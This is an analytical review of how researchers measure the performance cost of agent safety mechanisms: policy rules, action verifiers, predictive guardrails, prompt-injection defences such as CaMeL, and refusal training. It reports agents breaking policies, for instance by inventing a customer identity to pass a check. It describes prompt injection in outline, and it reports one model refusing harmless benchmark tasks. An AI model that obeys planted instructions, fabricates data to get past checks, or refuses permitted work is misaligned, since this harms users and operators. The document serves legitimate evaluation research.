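Potham kept the grid simple on purpose and never presented it as a realistic test. He argued that in a complex environment, nobody could tell whether an agent had failed because of the rule or because it misunderstood the task. In the forum post, he compares the benchmark to a canary in a coal mine, reasoning that if a model can't follow a rule about a red tile on a tiny grid, there is little reason to trust it with a complicated company policy. He says the reviewers considered the simplicity a limitation but accepted the work as a proof of concept.

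The argument has merit. A reader can see at a glance that the detour layout has a permitted route, which can be hard to establish for realistic tasks like those in *Authorization Drift*. A program can detect every violation without a human or AI judge. And if an effect is as large as the one in the detour layout, 60 trials per condition are enough to detect it. But the simplicity does not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the route, and the wall control would have been easy to add to such a small grid. Potham's poster also goes further than a pilot can support when it describes current safety mechanisms as "dangerously inadequate". In the forum post, he calls his results preliminary.

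The reviewers noted that Potham had used small models and that the best of them already followed some rules at or near 100% of the time. He agreed that the next step was to test larger models and harder layouts. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. In the study by Sandfuchs and colleagues, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every attempt in all three layouts, on grids far larger than Potham's. Such models would probably find his detour easily, and following the rule might then barely reduce their performance in that layout.

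## Checking actions before they run in customer-service tasks

Potham's agents could break the red-tile rule because nothing checked their moves before they ran. A developer can add a checker, usually another call to a language model, that reads each proposed action and blocks any that violate policy. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested such a checker in *The Verifier Tax*, using agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. The agents completed about as many tasks with the checker as without it, but processed two to three times as much text. However, the experiment is too small to rule out that the checker reduced successes by nearly half for one of the two models.

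### How the checker works

The tasks come from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to cancel a flight. The agent talks to the customer and calls programs that read or change the company's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the state the benchmark specifies. Sah and colleagues tested two open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three agent designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

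In the simplest design, Tool-Calling, the model proposes an action and the software runs it immediately. In Triad, the same model plays three roles in turn: a planner decides what to do next, an actor turns the plan into an action, and a verifier approves or rejects the action on general grounds. Triad-Safety is identical except that the verifier's prompt also contains the company's policy rules. Each model went through all the tasks three times with each design, which gives 150 airline trials and 345 retail trials per combination of model and design, and 2,970 trials in total.

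When the verifier rejects an action, the software does not run it. The actor receives the reason for the rejection and proposes something else. In one airline task, the actor tried to change a booking before it knew who the customer was. After the rejection, it apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and then completed the task. The actor gets three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejects all three, the software runs the last one anyway. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 trials with a verifier, and the agent completed the task in only one of those, so it had little effect on the success rate.

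All three designs include the company's policy in their prompts, so no condition is free of rules. The comparison therefore measures how much enforcing the rules lowers performance, beyond any reduction from having the agent read them.

### Safe success is not the cost of compliance

Sah and colleagues emphasise the safe success rate. If sᵢ is 1 when trial i succeeds and vᵢ is 1 when the agent breaks at least one rule in it, then over n trials

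safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

Without the checker, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of its airline trials, and its safe success rate was 0%. The 22.7-point gap is the share of trials in which the agent succeeded but broke a rule. Both rates come from the same trials under the same condition, so the gap doesn't measure how much safety rules reduce performance.

The gap between an agent's completion rate and its rate of completing tasks without breaking a rule can vary independently of the drop in completion that the rule causes. Suppose one agent completes 40% of its tasks with or without the rule, and breaks the rule in half of its successes. The gap is 20 points, but the rule causes no drop. If another agent completes 60% without the rule and 30% with it, and never breaks the rule when it is in force, the gap under the rule is zero and the drop is 30 points.

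*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measure for agents that operate business websites. Its "completion under policy" counts a task only if the agent finishes it without any violations. Across three agents, average completion was 24.3% and completion under policy was 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The agents saw the policies in every run, so this gap doesn't show how much following the policies lowers completion either. It is also a poor measure of caution. WebVoyager had the smallest gap (12.8% against 10.3%), which Levy and colleagues attribute to the agent rarely getting far enough for a policy to apply.

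Completion under policy also fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while plain completion hardly changed. Part of that fall is expected, because more policies give an agent more chances to break one. An agent that respects each policy 90% of the time, independently, would respect all six policies on a task in only 53% of trials. These rates are also higher than single-attempt rates would be, because Levy and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. Their best agent completed 20% of tasks within policy at least once in three attempts, but only 5% in all three.

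The verifier's instructions explain the very low safe success rates in *The Verifier Tax*. The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one retail trial, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the database accepted it. An agent can't verify a customer's identity without searching, so the verifier's prompt requires it to approve every identity search, which lets invented names through.

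The scoring also contains a contradiction. Sah and colleagues use a trial of GPT-OSS-20B on an airline task under Triad-Safety as an example of successful recovery. The agent confirms the customer's user ID, accepts the verifier's objection to a refund and transfers the customer to a human. Yet their results table shows a safe success rate of 0.0% for this combination. Either the auditing script found a violation that the description omits, or the trial is not among the 150 in the table.

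*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). This contradicts the original table, where SSR is equal or higher with the checker in all four combinations of model and task set. The survey does rate the certainty of the claim as very low, the bottom of its scale, because the evidence is one study on one benchmark with no confidence interval on its main figures.

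### What 150 trials can show

The cost of compliance here is the success rate of Tool-Calling minus that of Triad-Safety. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of trials, and Newcombe's method then gives an interval for each difference:

| Model and tasks | Without checker | With checker | Cost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 34 of 150 (22.7%) | 35 of 150 (23.3%) | −0.7 | −10 to 9 |
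| GLM-4-9B, airline | 43 of 150 (28.7%) | 38 of 150 (25.3%) | 3.3 | −7 to 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 73 of 345 (21.2%) | 74 of 345 (21.4%) | −0.3 | −6 to 6 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 17 of 345 (4.9%) | 19 of 345 (5.5%) | −0.6 | −4 to 3 |

Each airline difference is uncertain by about 10 points either way. For GLM-4-9B, a true loss of 13 points would eliminate 46% of its successes. The model's retail interval is narrow, but it completes only 5% of retail tasks, so a loss of 3 points would eliminate more than half of its successes there.

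These intervals treat all trials as independent, although the three trials of each task tend to have similar results. Accounting for that similarity could widen the intervals, and comparing results task by task could narrow them, but the published totals aren't detailed enough for either correction. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how system prompts affect agents' use of tools, reports such limits more fully. It estimates that, with about 252 trials per condition for each model, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is 10 to 13 points. It also notes that its standard errors are too small because the three runs per configuration are correlated.

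The experiment also can't isolate the verifier's effect, because Triad-Safety adds a planner as well. If the planner raised success by 5 points and the verifier lowered it by 5, the table would show no change. An agent with a planner and an actor but no verifier would separate the two effects, but the experiment has no such condition. Triad and Triad-Safety differ only in the verifier's policy rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of those rules but not of the verifier itself. On the airline tasks, success was 2.0 points lower with the rules for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.7 points lower for GLM-4-9B, and both differences are much smaller than the noise.

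Some of the airline tasks are faulty, too. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for agents uses a cleaned subset of the original 50 because, according to its *Benchmark* page, some refer to past dates that make the request impossible, among other defects. An agent fails an impossible task with or without a checker, so these tasks pull the measured performance cost towards zero.

It is unclear even whether the checker helped or hurt GLM-4-9B. The model had up to 30 turns per conversation, against 15 for GPT-OSS-20B, so Sah and colleagues also counted how many tasks it had completed by turn 15. Two of their tables give 20.7% with the checker. Without it, one table gives 17.3%, which would mean the checker helped, and the other gives 22.0%, which would mean it hurt.

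Computation clearly rose, since every turn now takes at least three model calls instead of one. Triad-Safety used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as Tool-Calling. Triad, which lacks the policy rules, used 2.2 to 2.7 times as many as Tool-Calling. Adding the rules to the verifier changed the total by between −6% and +4%, so almost all of the increase comes from having a planner and a verifier.

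### How to show that there is no loss

The null hypothesis in an ordinary significance test is that there is no difference, and a small experiment can rarely reject it, so running too few trials can easily produce a result of "no detectable loss". Showing that a checker is harmless requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the checker lowers performance.

An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss at least as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain at least that large. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests", or TOST. If each test uses the 5% level, the result is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval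 is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. A developer who doesn't mind if the checker improves success can run only the test for a loss, called a non-inferiority test.

For the airline tasks, the 90% interval for the drop in success rate runs from about −9 to 7 points for GPT-OSS-20B and from −5 to 12 for GLM-4-9B. Neither model passes with a margin of 5 points, and only GPT-OSS-20B passes with a margin of 10. But using the 10-point margin means treating the loss of over two fifths of GPT-OSS-20B's successes as unimportant.

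*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses the method with a stricter margin. It compares safety scores with and without different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's calls. The margin is 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy. On a test of social bias, a scaffold called ReAct changed the score by −0.21 points, with a 90% interval of −0.72 to 0.31. The whole interval is within 2 points of zero, so the scores count as equivalent. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons met this standard. Pooled over the benchmarks, ReAct's effect was both statistically significant and equivalent to zero, which is possible because a test with enough data can detect a difference too small to matter.

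An equivalence test can't make up for missing data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points, based on three run-level averages per condition. It calls the claim only suggestive because the researchers had not linked the 5,000 individual results across conditions and so couldn't compare them in pairs. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tried a different blocking mechanism on 15 τ-bench tasks. One model's successes rose from 7 to 8, and another's fell from 3 to 1. They describe every such comparison as inconclusive and claim no gain, which is appropriate for a sample of that size.

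### Standard errors that are standard deviations

In the main results table of *The Verifier Tax*, every entry has the form "mean ± standard error". One of them is the safe success rate of GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks without the checker, 0.7 ± 1.2. Only one success in 150 trials rounds to 0.7%, so one pass of 50 tasks must have had a rate of 2% and the other two 0%. The standard deviation of these three rates is

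√( (0.67² + 0.67² + 1.33²)/2 ) = 1.15

and their standard error is 1.15/√3 = 0.67. The printed 1.2 is the standard deviation.

The plain success rates are also consistent with the ± figures being standard deviations, not standard errors. A pass of 50 tasks can only produce rates in steps of 2 percentage points, so the mean and standard deviation are enough to work out the three rates, though not their order. Without the checker, GPT-OSS-20B must have scored 20%, 24% and 24%, and with it 18%, 26% and 26%. GLM-4-9B scored 24%, 30% and 32% without it, and 24%, 26% and 26% with it. Another table in the paper, on how often agents recover after a rejection, does seem to report standard errors, as labeled. Its entry of 16.7 ± 16.7 fits passes of 0%, 0% and 50%, which have a standard error of 16.7.

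Whether the number after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error can change what a reader concludes. With the checker, the safe success rate of GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks rose from 0.7 ± 1.2 to 4.7 ± 3.1. If the numbers after ± were standard errors, the 4-point rise would have a standard error of √(1.2² + 3.1²) = 3.3, too large to show that the checker works. Since they are standard deviations, the standard error of the rise is √3 times smaller, or 1.9. The rise is then 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, and the checker appears to work.

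The checker may well have helped, but this experiment can't establish that it did. With only three passes per condition, the threshold for significance is 2.78 standard errors, and the rise again falls short. Fisher's test on the counts, 1 safe success in 150 against 7 in 150, gives p = 0.07.

Three passes give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If pass rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half of the observed value to more than six times it, so a reported 1.2 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 7. GPT-OSS-20B has several safe success rates of 0.0 ± 0.0, but the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 150 trials extends to 2.5%.

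Even a correct standard error over passes would cover only part of the uncertainty. Sah and colleagues ran the agents at temperature zero and let the simulated customer vary, so differences between passes mainly reflect what the customer happens to say. All three passes use the same 50 tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with a different 50.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

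In a later study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with checkers that forecast an action's outcome. The comparison is cleaner because they added no planner. In one condition, the agent works without forecasts. In a second, it may ask for a forecast and is free to ignore it. In the strictest condition, the guardrail forecasts the outcome of each eligible action before it runs, blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high, and asks the agent for another.

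Four models worked in two environments: HarnessAudit, a set of office-style digital workflows, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. HarnessAudit scores completion from 0 to 100, with partial credit, while IS-Bench counts completed tasks.

| Model | HarnessAudit, no forecasts | HarnessAudit, strict guardrail | IS-Bench, no forecasts | IS-Bench, strict guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
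| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.6 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.1 | 88.2 | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.7 | 77.3 | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.8 | 85.2 | 97.5% | 94.0% |

Completion fell in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 8.4 points. Token use rose to 6.3 times the original level in HarnessAudit and 3.2 times in IS-Bench. Zhao and colleagues report no repeats, random seeds or error bars, so readers can't tell from the table alone whether these losses are noise.

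Zhao and colleagues accidentally repeated one of their baselines, which helps show how much scores vary when the condition stays the same. Their test of different forecasting models includes two more baselines for Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts. Completion was 84.1 and 84.8 in these, against 83.6 in the main comparison. This 1.2-point spread is as large as the drop the guardrail appeared to cause for that model. The 8.4-point drop for GLM-5.3-Flash is much larger and probably real, provided that its scores are about as stable as Qwen's. The guardrail may also cause a small drop for Qwen, since completion fell by 1.1 and 2.5 points in the two extra comparisons.

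The other accidental repeat is in IS-Bench. When forecasts were optional, GPT-5.6 Terra never used the forecast tool, so the guardrail could affect it only by mentioning that tool. Its completion rate still fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, and its rate of confirmed safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. This makes it hard to treat the 3.5-point fall under the strict guardrail as evidence that the guardrail lowers performance.

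Another difficulty with IS-Bench is that its checks sometimes can't determine whether a trial was safe. Zhao and colleagues therefore report two versions of the safe success rate, both of which count only confirmed safe successes. The first divides them by all scored trials, which in effect treats an undecided trial as a failure, and the second divides them by the trials that could be judged. With the strict guardrail, GPT-5.6 Terra's first rate falls from 27.5% to 26.0% while its second rises from 29.4% to 31.6%, so whether the guardrail appears to lower or raise safe success depends on which rate is used.

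Dividing one rate by the other gives the share of trials that could be judged. The remaining, undecided share was higher with the strict guardrail for all four models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose from about 7% to 18%. If all of Terra's undecided trials without the guardrail were safe successes and none of those with it were, the guardrail lowered Terra's safe success rate by 8 percentage points. In the opposite case, the guardrail raised the rate by 16 points.

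Unscored trials are a bigger worry. The percentages for Gemini 3.7 Flash fit 157 scored trials without forecasts but only 94 with the strict guardrail, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Those totals imply 32 confirmed safe successes without forecasts and 31 with the guardrail. The confirmed safe success rate therefore rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, which looks like the guardrail's best result in IS-Bench, only because fewer trials were scored. The change in completion also depends on the 63 missing trials. If they were attempts at the same tasks and the guardrail stopped them all, completion fell from 96% to 55%, but if the agent would have finished them all, it hardly fell.

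## Defences against planted instructions and a small loss on 97 tasks

Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as emails, web pages and shared files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Some defences restrict what the agent may do with outside text, and these restrictions can make it fail ordinary tasks when no attacker is present. Researchers often measure that loss on the same 97 tasks, which are too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points reliably. But for some of the failed tasks, anyone who reads the task can tell without statistics that the defence rules it out.

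### How AgentDojo counts ordinary tasks

The 97 tasks come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated office and consumer software. It has 40 tasks for an office workspace, 21 for the chat program Slack, 20 for travel booking and 16 for banking. A program checks whether the agent has completed each one. "Benign utility" is the success rate on these tasks when there is no attack. The benchmark also pairs each task with several attacker goals, producing 629 security cases.

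Debenedetti and colleagues published 95% intervals for all their results, but the intervals for ordinary tasks are too narrow. For example, Claude 3 Opus has a benign utility of 66.61% ± 3.69. No whole number of tasks out of 97 gives 66.61%, but 419 out of 629 does, and the normal-approximation formula gives ±3.69 with n = 629. Apparently each task's result was counted once for every attacker's goal paired with it, which is nine times for a banking task and five times for a Slack task. These repeated counts add no information, so the interval should be calculated with n = 97, which gives about ±9.4 points.

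Even with the wider intervals, one of their defences clearly improved performance. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the ordinary tasks without a defence and 85.5% when the software repeated the user's request after every action. The rise of 16.5 points is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that such defences help by putting more emphasis on the original request.

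### Seven tasks out of 97

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, restricts the agent much more. It divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes in advance which actions the agent can take. The other reads outside text, for example to summarise an email, but cannot take actions. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and can block any action that would use the data in a forbidden way.

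*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo. Whether the results support that claim depends on how small a loss we can detect with 97 tasks. Suppose an agent completes 82 of them without a defence (84.5%) and 75 with it (77.3%). If we treat the two conditions as separate samples, the loss of 7 points is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the defence might lower the completion rate by as much as 18 points or raise it by as much as 4.

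The agent attempted the same tasks in both conditions, so McNemar's paired test applies:

| Lost with the defence | Gained with the defence | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2 to 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 1 to 14 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.096 | −1 to 15 |

All three rows have the same two success rates. The defence demonstrably lowers the success rate in the top row, but chance could explain the difference in the bottom row.

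A pattern like the bottom row is quite realistic. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a defence that alters a model's internal state while it reads outside text. On one benchmark, the defended agent completed about 90% as many tasks as the undefended one, but only about 83% of the particular tasks the undefended one had completed. If both figures use the same scoring, then for every 100 tasks the undefended agent completed, the defended agent lost about 17 and gained about 7, which is almost the same ratio as 12 to 5.

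In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands out parts of each task to specialised agents. GPT-5.5 completed 71 of the 97 tasks when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 64 when a stricter version also controlled the messages between agents. The paper calls the additional loss from the stricter version generally modest. If the two sets of results are treated as unpaired, the interval for the seven-task loss is −6 to 20 percentage points, and the paper's tables don't show which tasks changed. Researchers who compare defences should therefore publish the result for every task in every condition, which for one model and one defence takes a table of 97 rows and two columns.

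### CaMeL's losses in a larger comparison

Peters-Gill and colleagues also compared CaMeL with no defence at all, and these losses are mostly too large to be noise. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, from which Newcombe's method gives an interval for each loss:

| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 97 | 37 of 97 | 40 | 27 to 52 |
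| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 of 97 | 41 of 97 | 34 | 20 to 46 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67 of 97 | 52 of 97 | 15 | 2 to 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27 of 97 | 13 of 97 | 14 | 3 to 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 of 97 | 71 of 97 | 13 | 2 to 24 |

All five intervals exclude zero. The published intervals for GPT-5.5's two success rates overlap, so a reader looking only at those might have missed the loss. The experiment ran without CaMeL's rules about forbidden uses of data, so the losses come from the division into two models and the fixed program. These losses may not carry over to a single agent, because every agent in the group worked under the same restriction.

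Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to lose less. GPT-5.5 did lose far less than GPT-4.1, but Claude Fable 5's result is harder to interpret because the model often refused harmless tasks, perhaps after recognising a security benchmark. Excluding the 52 tasks with refusals reduced its loss from 15 points to 7 (a drop from 41 to 38 completed tasks out of the remaining 45). The interval for the smaller loss is −8 to 21 points. Even if the model lost three tasks and gained none, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.25.

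The exclusion could also hide part of the loss. Subtracting the results for the remaining 45 tasks from the full results shows that successes on the 52 excluded tasks fell from 26 to 14. If CaMeL makes this model refuse more often, the extra refusals should count toward the loss. On another benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, the model lost 21 points while GPT-5.5 lost only 5, so a strong model can still have a large loss.

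### Tasks that a defence makes impossible

A defended agent can fail because the defence leaves no permitted way to do the task, or because the agent makes a mistake on a task that is still possible. Only the mistakes vary from trial to trial. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the defence forbids payments based on the contents of files, we can predict from reading the task that the agent will fail every trial.

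The cost of compliance excludes tasks that the defence makes impossible, but a published fall in benign utility usually combines them with tasks the model fails by mistake. Developers need to know about both kinds of failure, because a better model may make fewer mistakes, but an impossible task stays impossible until someone changes the defence.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, read all 97 AgentDojo tasks and sorted them by whether the agent has to see outside data before it can choose its actions. It has to for "Create a calendar event if one of my emails asks for a meeting", but not for "Send a summary of my emails to a colleague", since the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Their percentages correspond to 20 tasks that depend on outside data in this way: 2 of 40 in workspace, 2 of 20 in travel, 7 of 16 in banking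 and 9 of 21 in Slack. Their defence, FIDES, should ideally be able to complete the other 77, but it can complete a dependent task only if the necessary steps don't violate its policies.

They then examined FIDES's failures with GPT-4o and found that most "occur as intended". Many banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures were mistakes by the agent. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the untrusted names in the list then restricted what it could do. With the stronger model o1, success on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% under the same policies, so many of GPT-4o's failures there must have been avoidable.

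Inspection can also go wrong. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The password change should have been blocked, because judging a transaction means reading its untrusted description. The agent looked only at the amounts, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Costa and colleagues also found that a simpler agent with no access to untrusted text was credited with completing some tasks that require it, partly because it guessed and partly because the benchmark's checks were incomplete.

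Results from several models can supplement inspection, because one real success shows that a task is possible under the defence. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 71 of the 97 tasks with CaMeL, so at most 26 were impossible. GPT-4.1 lost at least 39 tasks, so at least 13 of those were possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to the program being fixed before the agent sees any data. A skilled model can often anticipate what the data might require and write a branch for each case, which would explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better.

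Losses by design don't vary between trials, but their number still depends on which tasks are chosen. The dependent tasks make up 5% of the workspace set and 44% of the banking set. A developer whose agent mainly handles invoices can't use the average over all 97 tasks to predict how much a defence will reduce the agent's performance.

### Three runs of the banking tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on the 16 banking tasks, with and without its rules about forbidden uses of data. They averaged the three runs of each task and treated the 16 tasks as independent observations. With GPT-5.2, the success rate was 66.7% ± 23.4 without the rules and 37.5% ± 26.6 with them. The 29-point fall looks inconclusive because the two intervals overlap widely.

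The intervals also show how consistently the agent completed each task. With the rules, it averaged 37.5% ± 26.6 over 16 tasks. That is the widest interval possible for that average, and it occurs only if every task succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. So the agent always completed the same 6 tasks and never completed the other 10. Without the rules, similar arithmetic gives 9 tasks that always succeeded, 3 that sometimes did and 4 that never did. At least 6 tasks that the agent could complete without the rules therefore failed every time with them. If the 6 tasks it completed with the rules were among the 9 that always succeeded without them, a paired interval for the loss would run from about 7 to 52 points.

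Impossible tasks would produce this kind of consistent failure, and Garby and colleagues say the rules make many of the tasks impossible. With the rules, MiMo-v2.5 had the same success rate and interval, so it also completed 6 tasks every time and never completed 10 others.

They also built an agent, Randori, which always enforces its rules but can write exemptions that let it use particular outside data in a sensitive action. Without exemptions, three of the 16 tasks are impossible because they require the agent to act on the contents of a file. Removing the exemptions lowered the number of successful trials from 36 to 30 out of 48 for Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 for MiMo-v2.5. With intervals of 20 points or more on each side, these falls could easily be mistaken for noise, but the three impossible tasks show that removing exemptions does cause a loss. They also limit the loss by design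 to 19 points. The measured losses were smaller, partly because two of the three tasks were difficult for the agent even with exemptions.

### Are the claims of low cost larger than the noise?

Garby and colleagues say Randori matches CaMeL without its rules "within confidence intervals", and describe this as security "at essentially no utility cost". With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75.0% ± 18.9 of its trials, against CaMeL's 66.7% ± 23.4. If the results are treated as unpaired, Randori's 8-point lead is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Randori could therefore be 22 points worse, and an equivalence test with any reasonable margin would fail. Comparing the agents task by task might narrow the interval, but 16 tasks are too few to show that there is no loss of utility.

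CounterSteer's result for the model Gemma-4-31B has the same weakness. Russinovich reports that the defence lowered the model's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 7.1 points and calls the drop "not significant". The undefended model had a perfect score, and the figures are consistent with 56 of 56 tasks without the defence and 52 of 56 with it. The model lost four tasks and could not have gained any. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125 and the mid-p version gives 0.063, so the loss is not significant. But Newcombe's interval for the loss runs from −1 to 17 points, so the true loss could be serious. With a perfect baseline, the model would have had to lose five tasks, or 9 points, for even the mid-p version to reach significance.

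Russinovich did repeat one test of ordinary tasks ten times, on a different benchmark with the model gpt-oss-20b. With the defence on, the model scored between 27 and 29 out of 37 in every run. Scores can also differ between hardware setups when no defence is used. Llama-3.1-8B completed 15 of the 56 AgentDojo tasks on one setup and 13 on another, a difference of 3.6 percentage points.

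## Models with and without refusal training on security tasks

Developers cannot switch off refusal training and run the agent again, as they can with a prompt rule or a defence. This training teaches models to decline harmful requests, but it may also obstruct legitimate security work, because looking for flaws in one's own software resembles preparing an attack on someone else's. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared official models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less. In two of four pairs, the altered model succeeded on security tasks far more often than chance can explain. But those two altered models also did far better on ordinary coding tasks, so the gap is not evidence that refusal training impairs security work.

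David and Gervais wrote 30 small tasks, six each for locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, showing that it can be triggered, confirming that a fix works, and writing a report. The agents worked with permission in an isolated local environment, on code with deliberately planted defects, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. Each model attempted every task with five seeds (starting values for the random numbers behind its output), for a total of 150 trials per model.

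### Twenty-one pairs against one

David and Gervais matched the trials by task and seed and applied McNemar's exact test. The split of the pairs in this table follows from their success totals and p-values:

| Models | Official version | Altered version | Only official succeeded | Only altered succeeded | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 1 | 21 | 0.000011 |
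| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 0 | 16 | 0.000031 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |

The p-value in the top row can be worked out by hand. The two versions of Gemma 4 31B had different outcomes in 22 pairs, and the altered version did better in 21 of them. If each version were equally likely to do better in any pair, there would be 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely results. The altered version does better in all 22 pairs in one of these results, and in exactly 21 pairs in 22 of them. Doubling the total of 23 to include equally extreme results in favour of the other version gives 46/4,194,304, or 0.000011.

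The altered versions of Qwen and Llama did worse than the official ones. Neither difference is significant, but both count against the idea that removing refusals generally makes a better security agent. David and Gervais classified 124 of the altered Llama's 150 trials as tool failures, compared with 35 for the official version, so the alteration may have changed much more than the tendency to refuse. The altered Gemma 4 26B did better than its official version, but it took at least one unsafe action in 5.3% of its trials.

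### Five seeds on one task are not five pairs

The p-value of 0.000011 is too small because the test treats all 150 pairs as independent, although the five pairs that share a task tend to have similar results.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with an extreme case. If a model gives the same answer every time, repeating the test adds no information, but each repeat adds more pairs in the same direction, and the p-value shrinks towards zero.

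Nearly the same thing happened in David and Gervais's study, on eight standard coding tasks. The altered Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 15 of 40 trials and the official version in none. Counting these as 15 independent pairs gives a p-value of 2/2¹⁵, or 0.00006. David and Gervais's test that treats each task as a single observation gives 0.25, which is 2/2³, the value for three tasks that all favour the same side. Since each task has five seeds, the 15 successes must be every trial of three tasks, with none from the other five.

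Their task-level test is a sign permutation test. For each task, they take the difference between the two versions' success rates over the five seeds. If the alteration made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. They therefore flip the signs at random many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Kübler and colleagues recommend the same procedure for repeated runs, and it remains valid with few tasks.

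On the security tasks, the p-value rises from 0.000011 to 0.024 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.000031 to 0.032 for Gemma 4 26B. Both gaps are still significant, but the evidence is far weaker than in the original test. If six tasks all favoured the same side, the p-value would be 2/2⁶ = 0.031, which is close to the 26B result, so the altered version's 16 successes apparently came from only six of the 30 tasks.

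### The same gap on ordinary coding tasks

David and Gervais set four conditions for attributing worse performance to safety training. The altered version had to succeed more often than the official one. The official version had to refuse more, hold back more actions or leave out more security-specific steps. Its failures had to occur at necessary security steps, not result from poor planning or clumsy tool use. Ordinary coding tasks had to show no comparable gap.

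To test this last condition, they ran every model on two sets of coding tasks that had nothing to do with security. One had 12 everyday jobs, such as finding a parsing error or explaining why a test fails, and the other had the eight standard tasks. The Gemma models failed the condition clearly:

| Task set | 31B official | 31B altered | 26B official | 26B altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 security tasks | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
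| 12 everyday coding tasks | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| 8 standard coding tasks | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Chance is also a poor explanation for the gaps on the everyday tasks. The altered 26B model succeeded in 31 of its 60 trials. Those successes must have covered at least seven tasks, so even the task-level test would give a p-value of 0.016 or less. Whatever held the official models back also affected them when they were fixing harmless code. A difference between two models can be far larger than chance would explain without being caused by safety rules.

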